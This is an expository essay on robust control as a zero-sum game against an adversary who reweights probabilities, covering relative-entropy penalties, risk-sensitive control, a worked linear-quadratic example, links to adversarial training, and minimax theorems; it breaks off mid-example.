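# Zero-sum games against an adversarial probability measure, and what they imply for adversarially trained policies

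## What does it mean for an adversary to choose the probability measure?

Robust control studies decision rules that still perform acceptably when the decision maker's model of the world is wrong. Its central device is a zero-sum game in which a controller picks a policy, an adversary then picks the probabilities that govern the outcome, and the adversary gains whatever the controller loses. Engineers, economists and statisticians all use versions of this game, and machine-learning researchers have adopted it under the name "adversarial training".

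The adversary can be purely hypothetical. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, describe a "malevolent second agent" whose purpose is to make the decision maker explore how fragile a candidate rule is. The worst this agent can do is a bound on how badly the rule can perform. Under certain conditions, it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first, and the robust policy is also the ordinary optimal policy for a decision maker who believes one particular, pessimistic probability model.

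### Reweighting a probability model

A policy π is a rule that determines the controller's action from what the controller has observed. Its cost C(π) also depends on chance. The controller starts with a probability model P, called the reference measure, but does not fully trust it. The expected cost under P is the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. The adversary replaces P with an adversarial measure Q, which changes the weights but not the costs.

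Suppose a policy for running a pump costs 100 if the pump fails and nothing otherwise. Under the probability measure P, the pump fails with probability 0.1, so the expected cost is 10. An adversary who replaces P with a measure Q that raises this probability to 0.2 raises the expected cost to 20. The density dQ/dP gives the ratio of the new probability to the old for each outcome, which is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for failure and 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 for survival. Multiplying each cost by the density and averaging under P gives the expectation under Q, here 0.1 × 2 × 100 = 20. *Robust mean field control* (Delarue and Lavigne, 2026) gives its adversary, "Nature", this power to reweight a historical measure for diffusions, which are random paths driven by continuous noise. In that setting, the density evolves over time. A density exists only if Q gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero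 under P.

Without some limit the adversary would simply make failure certain. The usual yardstick for a limit is relative entropy, the expected log-ratio of Q to P, taken under Q:

$$H(Q|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln \frac{dQ}{dP}\right].$$

For the pump, the relative entropy is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044. Making failure certain would raise it to ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Relative entropy is zero only when Q equals P. Swapping the two measures changes its value (to about 0.037 here), so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

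### A hard limit or a price

One way to restrain the adversary is to fix an ambiguity set 𝒬, the set of measures from which it may choose. The controller then solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[C(\pi)].$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey problems of this form and call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". The set might contain every measure within a given relative entropy of P, or every measure with a given mean and variance. The alternative is to let the adversary choose any Q but charge for the distance. With a penalty parameter θ, the price per unit of relative entropy, the controller solves

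$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{Q}\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C(\pi)] - \theta H(Q|P)\right\}.$$

A low θ means a strong adversary. In the pump example, an adversary limited to a relative entropy of 0.044 raises the failure probability to 0.2, and so does one that faces a penalty of θ ≈ 123 per unit of relative entropy. The match holds only for that policy. If another policy has the same 0.1 chance of failure under P but a failure cost of 200, the limited adversary still stops at 0.2, where it reaches its limit, while the penalized adversary gains more from distortion and goes to 0.36.

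Hansen and colleagues show how the solutions of the game with an entropy limit correspond to those of the game with an entropy penalty. The penalty parameter θ acts as a Lagrange multiplier on the limit, and for any solution of the game with a limit, some θ gives a penalty game with the same solution. To find a limit that corresponds to a given θ, they assume that the order of the two players' moves can be exchanged.

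### Why a cautious person might reason this way

The adversary represents ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which economists call ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. Taking an expectation under a measure P accounts for risk, and a set of measures is one way to represent not knowing which P is right.

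*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown mixture. A ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its colour wins 100 dollars. People commonly rate black and red equally within each urn, yet prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability measure fits these preferences, since it would have to make black and red in urn B each less likely than one half. The preferences do fit a set of measures if each bet is valued by its worst case over the set. If the share of black balls in urn B could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the worst-case expected win is 40 dollars on either colour, compared with 50 for urn A.

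The decision rule behind this calculation is max-min expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of measures and picks the highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a person's preferences follow this rule, for some utility function and some closed convex set of measures, exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Three are routine: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for options that are better in every state of the world. A fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing each of two options with the same constant option never reverses their ranking. Under classical expected utility, this must hold for mixtures with any option, which rules out a preference for hedging.

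The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. If a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In urn B, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to back gives an even chance of winning, no matter what the urn contains, so the worst-case expected winnings rise from 40 dollars to 50.

The theorem shows that worst-case reasoning is coherent, but not that it is required, and it doesn't determine which set a person should use. Hansen and colleagues find robust control attractive partly because it generates the whole set from a single approximating model and one number.

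### Committing first never helps

Write J(π, Q) for whatever the controller minimises and the adversary maximises, including the entropy charge if there is one, and suppose that every minimum and maximum below exists. The robust value is the best result the controller can guarantee when the adversary chooses after seeing the policy. The dual value is the result when the adversary commits to a measure and the controller responds optimally:

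$$\text{robust value} = \min_\pi \max_Q J(\pi,Q), \qquad \text{dual value} = \max_Q \min_\pi J(\pi,Q).$$

The dual value can never exceed the robust value, a fact known as weak duality. For any policy π and any measure Q,

$$\min_{\pi'} J(\pi',Q)\ \le\ J(\pi,Q)\ \le\ \max_{Q'} J(\pi,Q').$$

The left end does not depend on π and the right end does not depend on Q, so the inequality still holds after maximising the left end over Q and minimising the right end over π. A player never does better by committing first than by moving second, and often does worse. The duality gap is the robust value minus the dual value.

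A saddle point is a policy π\* and a measure Q\* that are each a best response to the other. If one exists, the gap is zero, because the adversary cannot raise the cost of π\* above J(π\*, Q\*) and the controller cannot achieve a lower cost against Q\*. The measure Q\* is then least favourable, meaning that it attains the dual value, and a controller who simply believed Q\* could choose π\*. Hansen and colleagues call this the Bayesian interpretation of a robust rule. Minimax theorems give conditions, mostly forms of convexity and compactness, under which the gap is zero.

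Nothing here depends on whether the problem concerns costs or rewards. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) has a controller who minimises a discounted sum of costs while an adversary maximises it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, have an agent who maximises a discounted return while an adversary minimises it. Setting the reward R equal to −C turns one into the other:

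$$\max_\pi \min_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[R(\pi)] = -\min_\pi \max_Q \mathbb{E}_Q[C(\pi)].$$

When the objective is a reward to be maximized, the robust value is below the dual value, so the gap is the dual value minus the robust value. The adversary's entropy penalty enters the objective with a plus sign.

### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game with a gap. The adversary sets a coin to heads or tails, and the controller names a face. The controller's loss is −1 if the call is correct and 1 if it is wrong. If neither player can randomize, whoever commits first always loses. The robust value, where the controller commits first, is therefore 1, and the dual value, where the adversary commits first, is −1, which leaves a gap of 2.

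Now let the controller call heads with probability p and the adversary show heads with probability q. The expected cost is

$$J(p,q) = -(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

At p = ½ the cost is zero whatever q is, and at q = ½ it is zero whatever p is. So p = q = ½ is a saddle point, and there is no longer a gap. The player who moves second sees the other's probability but not the result of the other's draw. If the adversary could see the controller's draw, randomising would not help the controller.

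| Who may randomise | Robust value | Dual value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Adversary only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Controller only | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most for robust control. An adversary who chooses a probability measure is already randomising, because a measure over outcomes is a mixture of outcomes, but that alone does not close the gap if the controller must use a deterministic policy.

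The robust policy is optimal for the least favourable measure, but matching pennies also shows that policies that are not robust can be optimal for it too. Against a fair coin, "always heads", "always tails" and every mixture of the two have an expected cost of zero, so every policy is a best response. But an adversary who knows that the controller always calls heads will show tails and raise the cost from 0 to 1. This increase is the policy's exploitability, the amount by which its result worsens when an adversary optimises against that policy in particular. Only the even mixture has an exploitability of zero, but a learner who trains only on data from the least favourable measure has no reason to prefer it to "always heads".

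### From the game to adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or environments that an adversary selects to make it fail. The standard formula for classifiers comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With w for the network's weights, P for the distribution of inputs x and labels y, L for the loss, and S for the set of allowed perturbations (say, changing each pixel of an image by at most a small amount), it is

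$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice the expectation becomes an average over a finite training set. An adversary that picks perturbations is also choosing a measure, because moving every input by its worst allowed perturbation turns P into a new distribution Q. Technicalities aside, the formula minimises the largest expected loss over all the distributions that allowed perturbations can produce. This ambiguity set differs from an entropy ball because a shifted image usually had probability zero under the training data, so Q has no density with respect to P and its relative entropy is infinite. In reinforcement learning, the adversary's disturbances likewise change the probabilities of whole trajectories.

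Training against a worst case does not guarantee robustness. As Mądry and colleagues point out, if the adversarial loss is small, then by definition no allowed attack can succeed. But training may not make the loss small, because the outer minimisation is not convex in the weights and the inner maximisation is not concave in the perturbation. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their best network classified 46 per cent of images correctly under attack, which is progress, but its adversarial loss was still far from zero.

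Measuring the loss is also difficult, because a search for the worst perturbation may miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, but they acknowledged that isolated, much worse points could exist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that practitioners restart the search because a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that attacks usually maximise a smooth upper bound on classification error instead of the error itself, and this bound can rise without any new errors. Training on such attacks therefore doesn't guarantee a gain in robustness.

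The same inference now appears in work on language models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train one model both to write harmful prompts and to answer them safely. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is a saddle point, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to the lowest possible score. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

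Liu and colleagues state that this describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. Their actual training reward also penalises refusals of harmless prompts, so the defender that refuses everything no longer works as the fallback. The argument instead needs a policy that is safe on every prompt and still answers the harmless ones, and whether a given network can represent such a policy is an empirical question. In their experiments, training did reduce attack success rates, by up to 95 per cent for models that had already had safety training, but a benchmark tests only a finite list of the attacks that the theorem covers.

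## How does a relative-entropy penalty turn the game into a solvable control problem?

When a system runs over time, the adversary must choose a probability for every possible path. A relative-entropy penalty makes this very large choice manageable through two classical results. Girsanov's theorem turns the change of measure into an added drift in the system, with a simple formula for the penalty. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the adversary's best result in closed form, which leaves an ordinary control problem with an unusual objective.

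### A change of measure is a push

Take a system whose state X follows the controlled diffusion

$$dX_t = b(X_t,u_t)\,dt + \sigma(X_t,u_t)\,dW_t.$$

The control u is the action the policy prescribes at time t, the drift b is the average velocity of the state, and σ scales the noise. Under the reference measure P, W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increment over an interval of length Δ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance Δ, independent of the past. The total cost C(π) is the integral of the cost rate c(X, u) along the path up to a final time T.

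Suppose the adversary shifts the mean of one noise increment from zero to hΔ. The relative entropy between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance, here (hΔ)²/(2Δ) = ½h²Δ. The adversary can do this in every interval and let h depend on the past. Adding up the charges and averaging them under Q gives

$$H(Q|P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\int_0^T |h_t|^2\,dt\right].$$

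Girsanov's theorem makes this exact in continuous time. Let the adversary choose the density

$$\frac{dQ}{dP} = \exp\left(\int_0^T h_t\cdot dW_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\int_0^T |h_t|^2\,dt\right),$$

and suppose that it averages to one under P, as a density must. Then under Q the noise W is no longer a Brownian motion, but W minus the accumulated push is. Call that new Brownian motion W^Q. Substituting dW = h dt + dW^Q into the diffusion gives

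$$dX_t = \left(b(X_t,u_t) + \sigma(X_t,u_t)\,h_t\right)dt + \sigma(X_t,u_t)\,dW^Q_t.$$

Applying the same substitution to the logarithm of the density gives ∫h·dW^Q + ½∫|h|²dt. The first term has mean zero under Q when the expected squared push is finite, so the relative entropy is the expectation of the second term under Q.

Considering only pushes does not weaken the adversary. Léonard (2011), in *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition*, proves that any measure with finite relative entropy to a continuous reference process differs from it by a drift of this kind, apart from a possible change in the starting distribution. The relative entropy is at least that of the starting distribution plus half the expected squared push, with equality if the reference equation determines the law of its solution uniquely, as it does when b and σ are reasonably smooth. For Brownian motion, Lehec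 (2010), in *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities*, gives a short proof that builds the push from the density. At each moment, h is the rate at which the running estimate of the density responds to new noise, divided by that estimate.

Lehec also proves an inequality for an adversary who uses private randomness, such as a coin toss that decides whether to push left or right. The entropy of the resulting path law is then at most half the expected squared push. It can be strictly less because an observer of the path doesn't see the coin, and in that case a penalty based on the squared push is too large. The formula with equality applies to pushes that depend only on the noise path.

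The adversary also cannot change the volatility σ without making the penalty infinite. As the time grid gets finer, the sum of a path's squared increments determines its volatility exactly, so a path with the wrong volatility has probability zero under P. Hansen and colleagues accordingly let their adversary alter the drift but not the volatility. Any drift the adversary adds must also act through σ. If noise affects a car's velocity but not its position directly, the adversary can push the velocity but cannot make the position change at any rate other than that velocity. An entropy penalty therefore covers only forces that noise could hide, so a designer who worries about a wrong σ needs a different ambiguity set.

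### Removing the adversary

Now fix the policy, so that the cost C is simply a random number. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives the most that the adversary can achieve:

$$\max_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \theta H(Q|P)\right\} = \theta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{C/\theta}\right].$$

The proof is short. Let Q\* be the measure whose density with respect to P is proportional to exp(C/θ). Its logarithm is C/θ minus the constant ln E_P[exp(C/θ)]. Splitting the log-ratio of Q to P into the log-ratio of Q to Q\* plus that of Q\* to P gives, for any Q of finite entropy,

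$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] - \theta H(Q|P) = \theta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{C/\theta}\right] - \theta H(Q|Q^*).$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two measures are equal, so Q\* is the adversary's unique best choice. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) gives this argument for bounded costs. In the pump example with θ ≈ 123, the formula gives about 14.5, which is the expected cost of 20 minus an entropy penalty of 5.5.

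Unbounded costs need an extra condition, because the average of exp(C/θ) may be infinite. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (2026) uses such a cost, the square of an investor's terminal error. The investor estimates the state of the market from prices with a rule built for the reference model, and keeps using that rule while the adversary distorts the law of the prices. The paper assumes that the exponential average stays finite for a slightly larger exponent than the game uses, which ensures that the worst measure has finite entropy and the maximum exists. The game then reduces to a problem without an adversary, in which the investor minimises an exponential average under the reference measure.

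For the controller of a diffusion, the same step leaves

$$\min_\pi\ \theta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{C(\pi)/\theta}\right].$$

Control theorists call this risk-sensitive control. The exponential gives extra weight to paths with very high costs. When θ is large, the objective is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_P[C] + \frac{1}{2\theta}\,\mathrm{Var}_P(C),$$

an expansion that *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) uses to explain why such a controller avoids variable costs. For the pump, the variance is 900 and the approximation gives 13.6, most of the way from 10 to 14.5.

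A controller who trusts P but dislikes variable costs therefore makes the same choices as one who is neutral about risk but doubts P. Hansen and colleagues credit David Jacobson (1973) and Peter Whittle (1981) with first showing, for linear systems with quadratic costs, that a robust penalty problem yields the risk-sensitive rule. A learner that minimised the exponential cost in a single simulator would be robust to this adversary without training against one, because it would have the same policy as a learner that solved the penalised game. Finding that minimum may still be difficult, since a few very costly paths can dominate an exponential average.

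Combining Donsker–Varadhan with Girsanov gives a third form of the problem, known as the Boué–Dupuis formula. Lehec proves it for any cost that depends on the noise path and is bounded from below:

$$\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{C(W)/\theta}\right] = \sup_h\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[C\left(W + \int h\,dt\right) - \frac{\theta}{2}\int |h_t|^2\,dt\right].$$

On the right, the probabilities stay fixed and the adversary shifts the noise path. *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis* (2025) uses a game of this type to study long-run average costs. In that game, an auxiliary control shifts the noise, and the controller's action responds to the shifted path.

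The squared penalty on the push is specific to relative entropy. *Robust mean-field games under entropy-based uncertainty* (2026) penalises the adversary using other convex functions of the push h, which leads to a generalised entropy. Ordinary relative entropy is the case where the function is ½|h|². The paper studies a game among very many similar players, each of whom responds to the distribution of all the others. A central condition is still that suitable exponential averages exist.

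### Solving the game one moment at a time

The exponential formula eliminates the adversary but does not yet tell the controller what to do. For that, let V(x) be the value of the game when the state is x, and suppose that both players discount the future at rate ρ. Over a short time, the controller pays c, the adversary pays (θ/2)|h|², and the state moves. Balancing these effects gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman–Isaacs equation:

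$$\rho V = \min_u \max_h\left\{c(x,u) - \frac{\theta}{2}|h|^2 + \nabla V\cdot(b + \sigma h) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}\left(\sigma\sigma^\top \nabla^2 V\right)\right\}.$$

The last term is the effect of noise on the average value when V is curved. Only two terms involve h, a linear gain and a quadratic charge. Setting the derivative to zero gives the worst push and what it earns:

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\theta}\sigma^\top\nabla V, \qquad \text{net gain to the adversary} = \frac{1}{2\theta}\left|\sigma^\top\nabla V\right|^2.$$

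The adversary pushes in the direction in which the future cost rises fastest, and pushes harder where noise is larger. Substituting h\* back leaves an equation with a minimum over u only. The extra term is 1/(2θ) times the variance that noise adds to V per unit of time, so it acts as the variance penalty of risk-sensitive control, applied at each moment. The equation may have several solutions, and Hansen and colleagues point out that a verification theorem is needed to identify the true value function.

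Discounting changes the connection with the exponential cost. If the controller applied the exponential formula to a total discounted cost, costs at time t would be scaled by exp(−ρt) while the entropy penalty kept its weight θ. Relative to costs at time t, that weight would grow as θ exp(ρt), and the adversary's distortion would shrink toward zero. Hansen and colleagues discount the entropy penalty too, which keeps its relative weight constant and allows a lasting distortion. A constant distortion h has infinite total entropy over an infinite horizon, but its discounted entropy is h²/(2ρ). The matching risk-sensitive problem then has to adjust the continuation value for risk at each moment, instead of adjusting the total cost once.

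The formula for h\* also requires the players to know the gradient of V. Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, notes that reinforcement-learning systems usually approximate V with a neural network, whose gradient can be unreliable. Qi lets the adversary perturb the gradient as well, within a small ball, and proves that V is then no longer quadratic, even when the dynamics are linear and the running cost is quadratic. The problem therefore loses the quadratic form that makes the standard case solvable by hand.

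### A worked example

Consider a single state that the controller tries to keep near zero. With the adversary's push included, it follows

$$dX = (u+h)\,dt + dW,$$

with running cost ½(x² + u²) and entropy charge (θ/2)h². Both players care about the long-run average. A constant λ, the average value per unit of time, then replaces ρV in the equation:

$$\lambda = \min_u\max_h\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2+u^2) - \tfrac{\theta}{2}h^2 + V'(x)(u+h) + \tfrac{1}{2}V''(x)\right\}.$$

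Since u and h appear in separate terms, the minimum and maximum can trade places here. Try V(x) = ½px². The best control is u = −px and the worst push is h = px/θ. Substituting both gives

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\left(1 - p^2 + \frac{p^2}{\theta}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}p.$$

The left side does not depend on x, so the bracket must vanish:

$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-1/\theta}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{p}{2}.$$

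An infinite penalty θ rules out any distortion and gives the ordinary controller, which has a gain of 1. At θ = 3 the gain is 1.225, so the robust controller reacts more strongly to any departure from zero.

To compare the two, take any policy u = −kx. Under P the state settles into a distribution with variance 1/(2k), so the average cost is (1 + k²)/(4k). Solving the adversary's problem against that particular policy gives its penalised worst case:

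$$\frac{\theta}{2}\left(k - \sqrt{k^2 - \frac{1+k^2}{\theta}}\right).$$

| θ | Robust gain | Its cost under P | Its penalised worst case | Penalised worst case of gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.054 | 0.501 | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| 3 | 1.225 | 0.510 | 0.612 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 1.414 | 0.530 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| 1.5 | 1.732 | 0.577 | 0.866 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 3.317 | 0.905 | 1.658 | infinite |
| 1 or less | none | – | infinite | infinite |

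At θ = 3, the cost under the reference model is 0.500 for gain 1 and 0.510 for the robust gain. In the penalised worst case, the costs are 0.634 and 0.612, so the robust gain lowers the cost there by about twice as much as it raises it under the reference model. Below θ = 2, the adversary can raise the net cost of gain 1 without limit, while a larger gain can still keep the net cost bounded.

No policy works at θ = 1, the breakdown point, because the adversary can set h = −u and cancel the control completely. The control adds ½u² to the controller's cost, and the adversary's penalty for cancelling it is (θ/2)u², which is no larger than ½u² when θ is at most 1. The state then follows a Brownian motion, so its mean square grows in proportion to time and the net average cost grows without bound.

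The breakdown point depends on the noise. Scaling the noise from dW to σdW, and the push from h to σh, changes the gain to 1/√(1 − σ²/θ) and moves the breakdown point to θ = σ². The ordinary gain is 1 for every σ. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, describes the same pattern in discrete time with many state variables. The risk-sensitive solution requires a certain matrix to stay positive, and more noise or more sensitivity to risk makes this condition more likely to fail, because the exponential average may diverge.

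Jang also considers a controller that deliberately adds random noise to its actions, as some systems do to explore or to detect intruders. If the cost counts the action actually taken, the noise raises the cost but leaves the optimal gain unchanged. Randomising helped the controller in matching pennies, but it doesn't help here. The exponential average includes the added noise, so the corresponding adversary can reweight it too.

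### Paying for entropy or working within a limit

Control engineers arrived at the entropy game by starting with a hard limit on relative entropy. Petersen, James and Dupuis (2000), in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*, studied discrete-time systems in which the relative entropy of the true noise distribution with respect to a nominal one is bounded. Hansen and colleagues adapted their argument to continuous time and discounted entropy.

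For a fixed policy, the link between a limit κ on relative entropy and a penalty on it rests mainly on convexity. The expected cost is linear in Q, relative entropy is convex in Q, and P lies strictly inside any positive limit. If the worst-case cost within the limit is finite, these facts guarantee a multiplier θ ≥ 0 for which the penalised problem has the same value once the constant θκ is added back. The multiplier is zero if the limit doesn't bind, as in the pump example when κ exceeds 2.30, the relative entropy of certain failure.

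The right multiplier depends on the policy, which complicates matters when the controller is choosing the policy too. Write L(κ) for the value of the game with a limit and V(θ) for the value of the game with a price. Going from the limit to the price is still easy:

$$L(\kappa) = \min_\theta\left\{V(\theta) + \theta\kappa\right\}.$$

The controller minimises over policies and the multiplier is also chosen to minimise, so the two minimisations can be done in either order. Recovering V from L uses the reverse formula, V(θ) = max over κ of [L(κ) − θκ], which requires swapping the controller's minimum with the maximum over κ. That swap relies on the assumption about the order of moves. Even under that assumption, θ and κ need not correspond one-to-one.

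In the worked example, each penalty θ corresponds to exactly one hard limit on entropy. At θ = 3, the worst-case adversary against the robust gain of 1.225 uses 0.051 units of entropy per unit of time. This raises the expected cost to 0.765, and subtracting 3 × 0.051 gives the penalised value of 0.612. If the adversary instead had a hard limit of 0.051 per unit of time, the controller would choose the same gain, with a worst-case expected cost of 0.765. A gain of 1 would have a worst-case expected cost of 0.783 under the same limit.

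As θ falls towards 1, the corresponding limit on relative entropy rises to infinity. Every finite limit therefore corresponds to some θ above 1, so the game with a limit never breaks down, although very loose limits require very strong reactions. The penalized game has no finite value at θ = 1 because the penalty is too weak to restrain the adversary.

A limit is also easier to interpret statistically. Relative entropy is the average of a log-ratio, which is the usual measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. At 0.051 per unit of time, the expected log-ratio takes about 20 units of time to reach 1, which is still weak evidence. Hansen and colleagues cite earlier work by Evan Anderson with Hansen and Sargent that chooses θ on similar grounds, so that the adversary's models would be hard to distinguish from the reference model with the available data.

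In a small example from Petersen's overview, a Gaussian number has mean 0 and variance 1, the cost is half its square, and the entropy limit is ½. If the adversary could only shift the mean, the worst expected cost would be 1. If it can choose any distribution within the limit, the worst expected cost is 1.573, at a multiplier of about 1.47. The worst distribution keeps the mean at zero and raises the variance to about 3.15. For multipliers of 1 or less, the exponential average is infinite, as in the control example. In a diffusion, the adversary cannot raise the variance of the noise directly, but it can spread out the state by pushing it away from zero with h = px/θ.

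In the control problems that Petersen describes, the entropy limit varies with the system's behavior. It equals a constant plus half the expected sum of squares of a chosen signal, built from the state and the control. The adversary can therefore deviate more when the signal is large, which lets the set include errors in the dynamics as well as in the noise. For example, the limit is satisfied by the measure that results when an unknown matrix of norm at most 1 feeds the signal back into the system. The designer solves a risk-sensitive problem for each value of the multiplier, then searches for the value that gives the lowest bound. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* extends the method to an infinite horizon with a controller that receives only noisy measurements.

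Petersen tested the method on a simulated two-state system over 500 steps, with one unknown coefficient between −1 and 1. The standard controller was slightly better when the coefficient was zero, as the reference model assumed, but the robust controller was much better over the range as a whole. This is the same trade-off as in the table above, though here the error was a specific fault in the dynamics rather than a disturbance that an adversary had optimised.

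### Optimal for the worst-case measure, but in what sense?

At θ = 3, the worst push against the robust policy is h = 0.408x. This changes the dynamics to dX = (0.408X + u)dt + dW^Q, which is unstable without control. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen, in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*, find more generally that the worst case under an entropy limit can be the nominal system with altered parameters. The robust gain is 1.225, while the best gain for the altered system is 1.488, so the robust policy is not the ordinary optimal policy for that system.

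The discrepancy comes from what the controller holds fixed. A measure Q\* is a law for the noise path, and it does not change when the controller changes policy. To write it down, let X̄ be the state that the robust policy would produce from a given noise path. Under Q\* the noise has drift 0.408X̄, whatever the controller actually does. The controller's own state x and the reference state X̄ then follow

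$$dx = (u + 0.408\bar X)\,dt + dW^Q, \qquad d\bar X = -0.816\bar X\,dt + dW^Q.$$

Hansen and colleagues use this device, which economists know as "big X, little x". The controller can influence x but not X̄. Minimising the long-run average of ½(x² + u²), with no adversary left, gives

$$u = -(x + 0.225\bar X).$$

If the two states start at the same point, they stay together, and the control is u = −1.225x, the same as under the robust policy. If they start apart, the difference decays as exp(−t). So the robust policy is optimal for Q\* along the path it generates, but after a departure from that path, the best response to Q\* is a different rule.

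The 1 and the 0.225 in the gain correspond to two steps in the controller's calculation. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, show that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a robust controller can first solve the problem as if it knew the future disturbances, and then replace them with forecasts. The first step is the same as for a controller that trusts its model, and only the forecasts are distorted. In the example, the controller reacts to its own state with the ordinary gain of 1, and the other 0.225 offsets the push it expects from now on, with a push s units of time ahead weighted by exp(−s). Jang writes that certainty equivalence fails for risk-sensitive control, meaning that the final gain depends on the amount of noise. Both statements hold, because in Hansen and Sargent's account the noise affects the gain through the distorted forecasts.

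Suppose instead that the push is a fixed rule, h = 0.408x, applied to whatever state the controller brings about. The controller can now weaken the push by holding x closer to zero. Minimising the expected cost gives q² − 0.816q − 1 = 0 for the gain q, with the positive solution q = 1.488. The average cost is 0.744, compared with 0.765 for the robust gain in the same system.

The difference comes from dropping the entropy charge. If the charge stays in the objective, a controller who weakens the adversary's push also reduces the amount subtracted from the cost. With h = 0.408x, the charge is 0.25x², half of the state's running cost, and subtracting it brings the best gain back to 1.225. When Q\* is a fixed law of the noise, the charge is a constant that no policy can affect, so leaving it out doesn't change the best policy.

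A learner trained in a simulator whose dynamics include the drift 0.408x, and scored only on cost, would therefore tend toward a gain of 1.488. The cost of that gain is 0.540 under P and 0.629 in the penalised worst case at θ = 3, and the robust gain has a lower cost in both cases.

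## When can the order of the two moves be exchanged?

In the worked example, the control and the adversary's push appeared in separate terms, so the minimum and maximum could be taken in either order at each moment. Most games do not separate like this, and the exchange must then be justified by a theorem, usually one that Maurice Sion proved in 1958.

### Sion's minimax theorem

Let the controller choose x from a set M and the adversary choose y from a set N, and let v(x, y) be the controller's cost. In the form that Delarue and Lavigne use, the theorem has three hypotheses:

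- M and N are convex, and M is compact.
- For each fixed y, v is convex and lower semicontinuous in x.
- For each fixed x, v is concave and upper semicontinuous in y.

The robust value then equals the dual value. The controller has a choice that attains its minimum, but the adversary may only be able to approach its supremum. If N is also compact, the adversary can attain its supremum and the game has a saddle point. If only one set is compact, it can be the adversary's instead, because multiplying v by −1 swaps the players' roles.

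A convex set contains every average of two of its members, and a convex cost is never higher at an average than the average of the two costs. Together they let a player hedge. Matching pennies without randomisation has a gap because neither player can choose anything between heads and tails. (Sion's original version asks for slightly less than a convex cost. The choices that keep the cost below any given level must form a convex set, and the mirror image must hold for the adversary.)

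Compactness prevents choices from growing without bound or approaching a limit outside the set. Suppose each player chooses any real number and the controller pays the sum. This cost is linear in both numbers, yet the robust value is plus infinity and the dual value is minus infinity, because whoever moves second can make the sum as large or as small as they like. Restricting one player to numbers between 0 and 1 makes the two values equal, though still infinite.

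A lower semicontinuous cost can drop suddenly at a limit but cannot jump up, so if a convergent sequence of choices brings the cost down towards some level, the cost at their limit is no higher than that level. Upper semicontinuity rules out sudden drops instead, so if the adversary's choices converge and push the cost up towards some level, the cost at their limit is at least that level.

### A game with no value

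Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957 what can go wrong when only this last hypothesis fails. The adversary picks x and the controller picks y, both between 0 and 1. The controller's cost is −1 if y lies strictly between x and x + ½, 0 if y equals x or x + ½, and 1 otherwise. Both players may randomise freely, so their sets of mixtures are convex and compact, and the expected cost is linear in each mixture.

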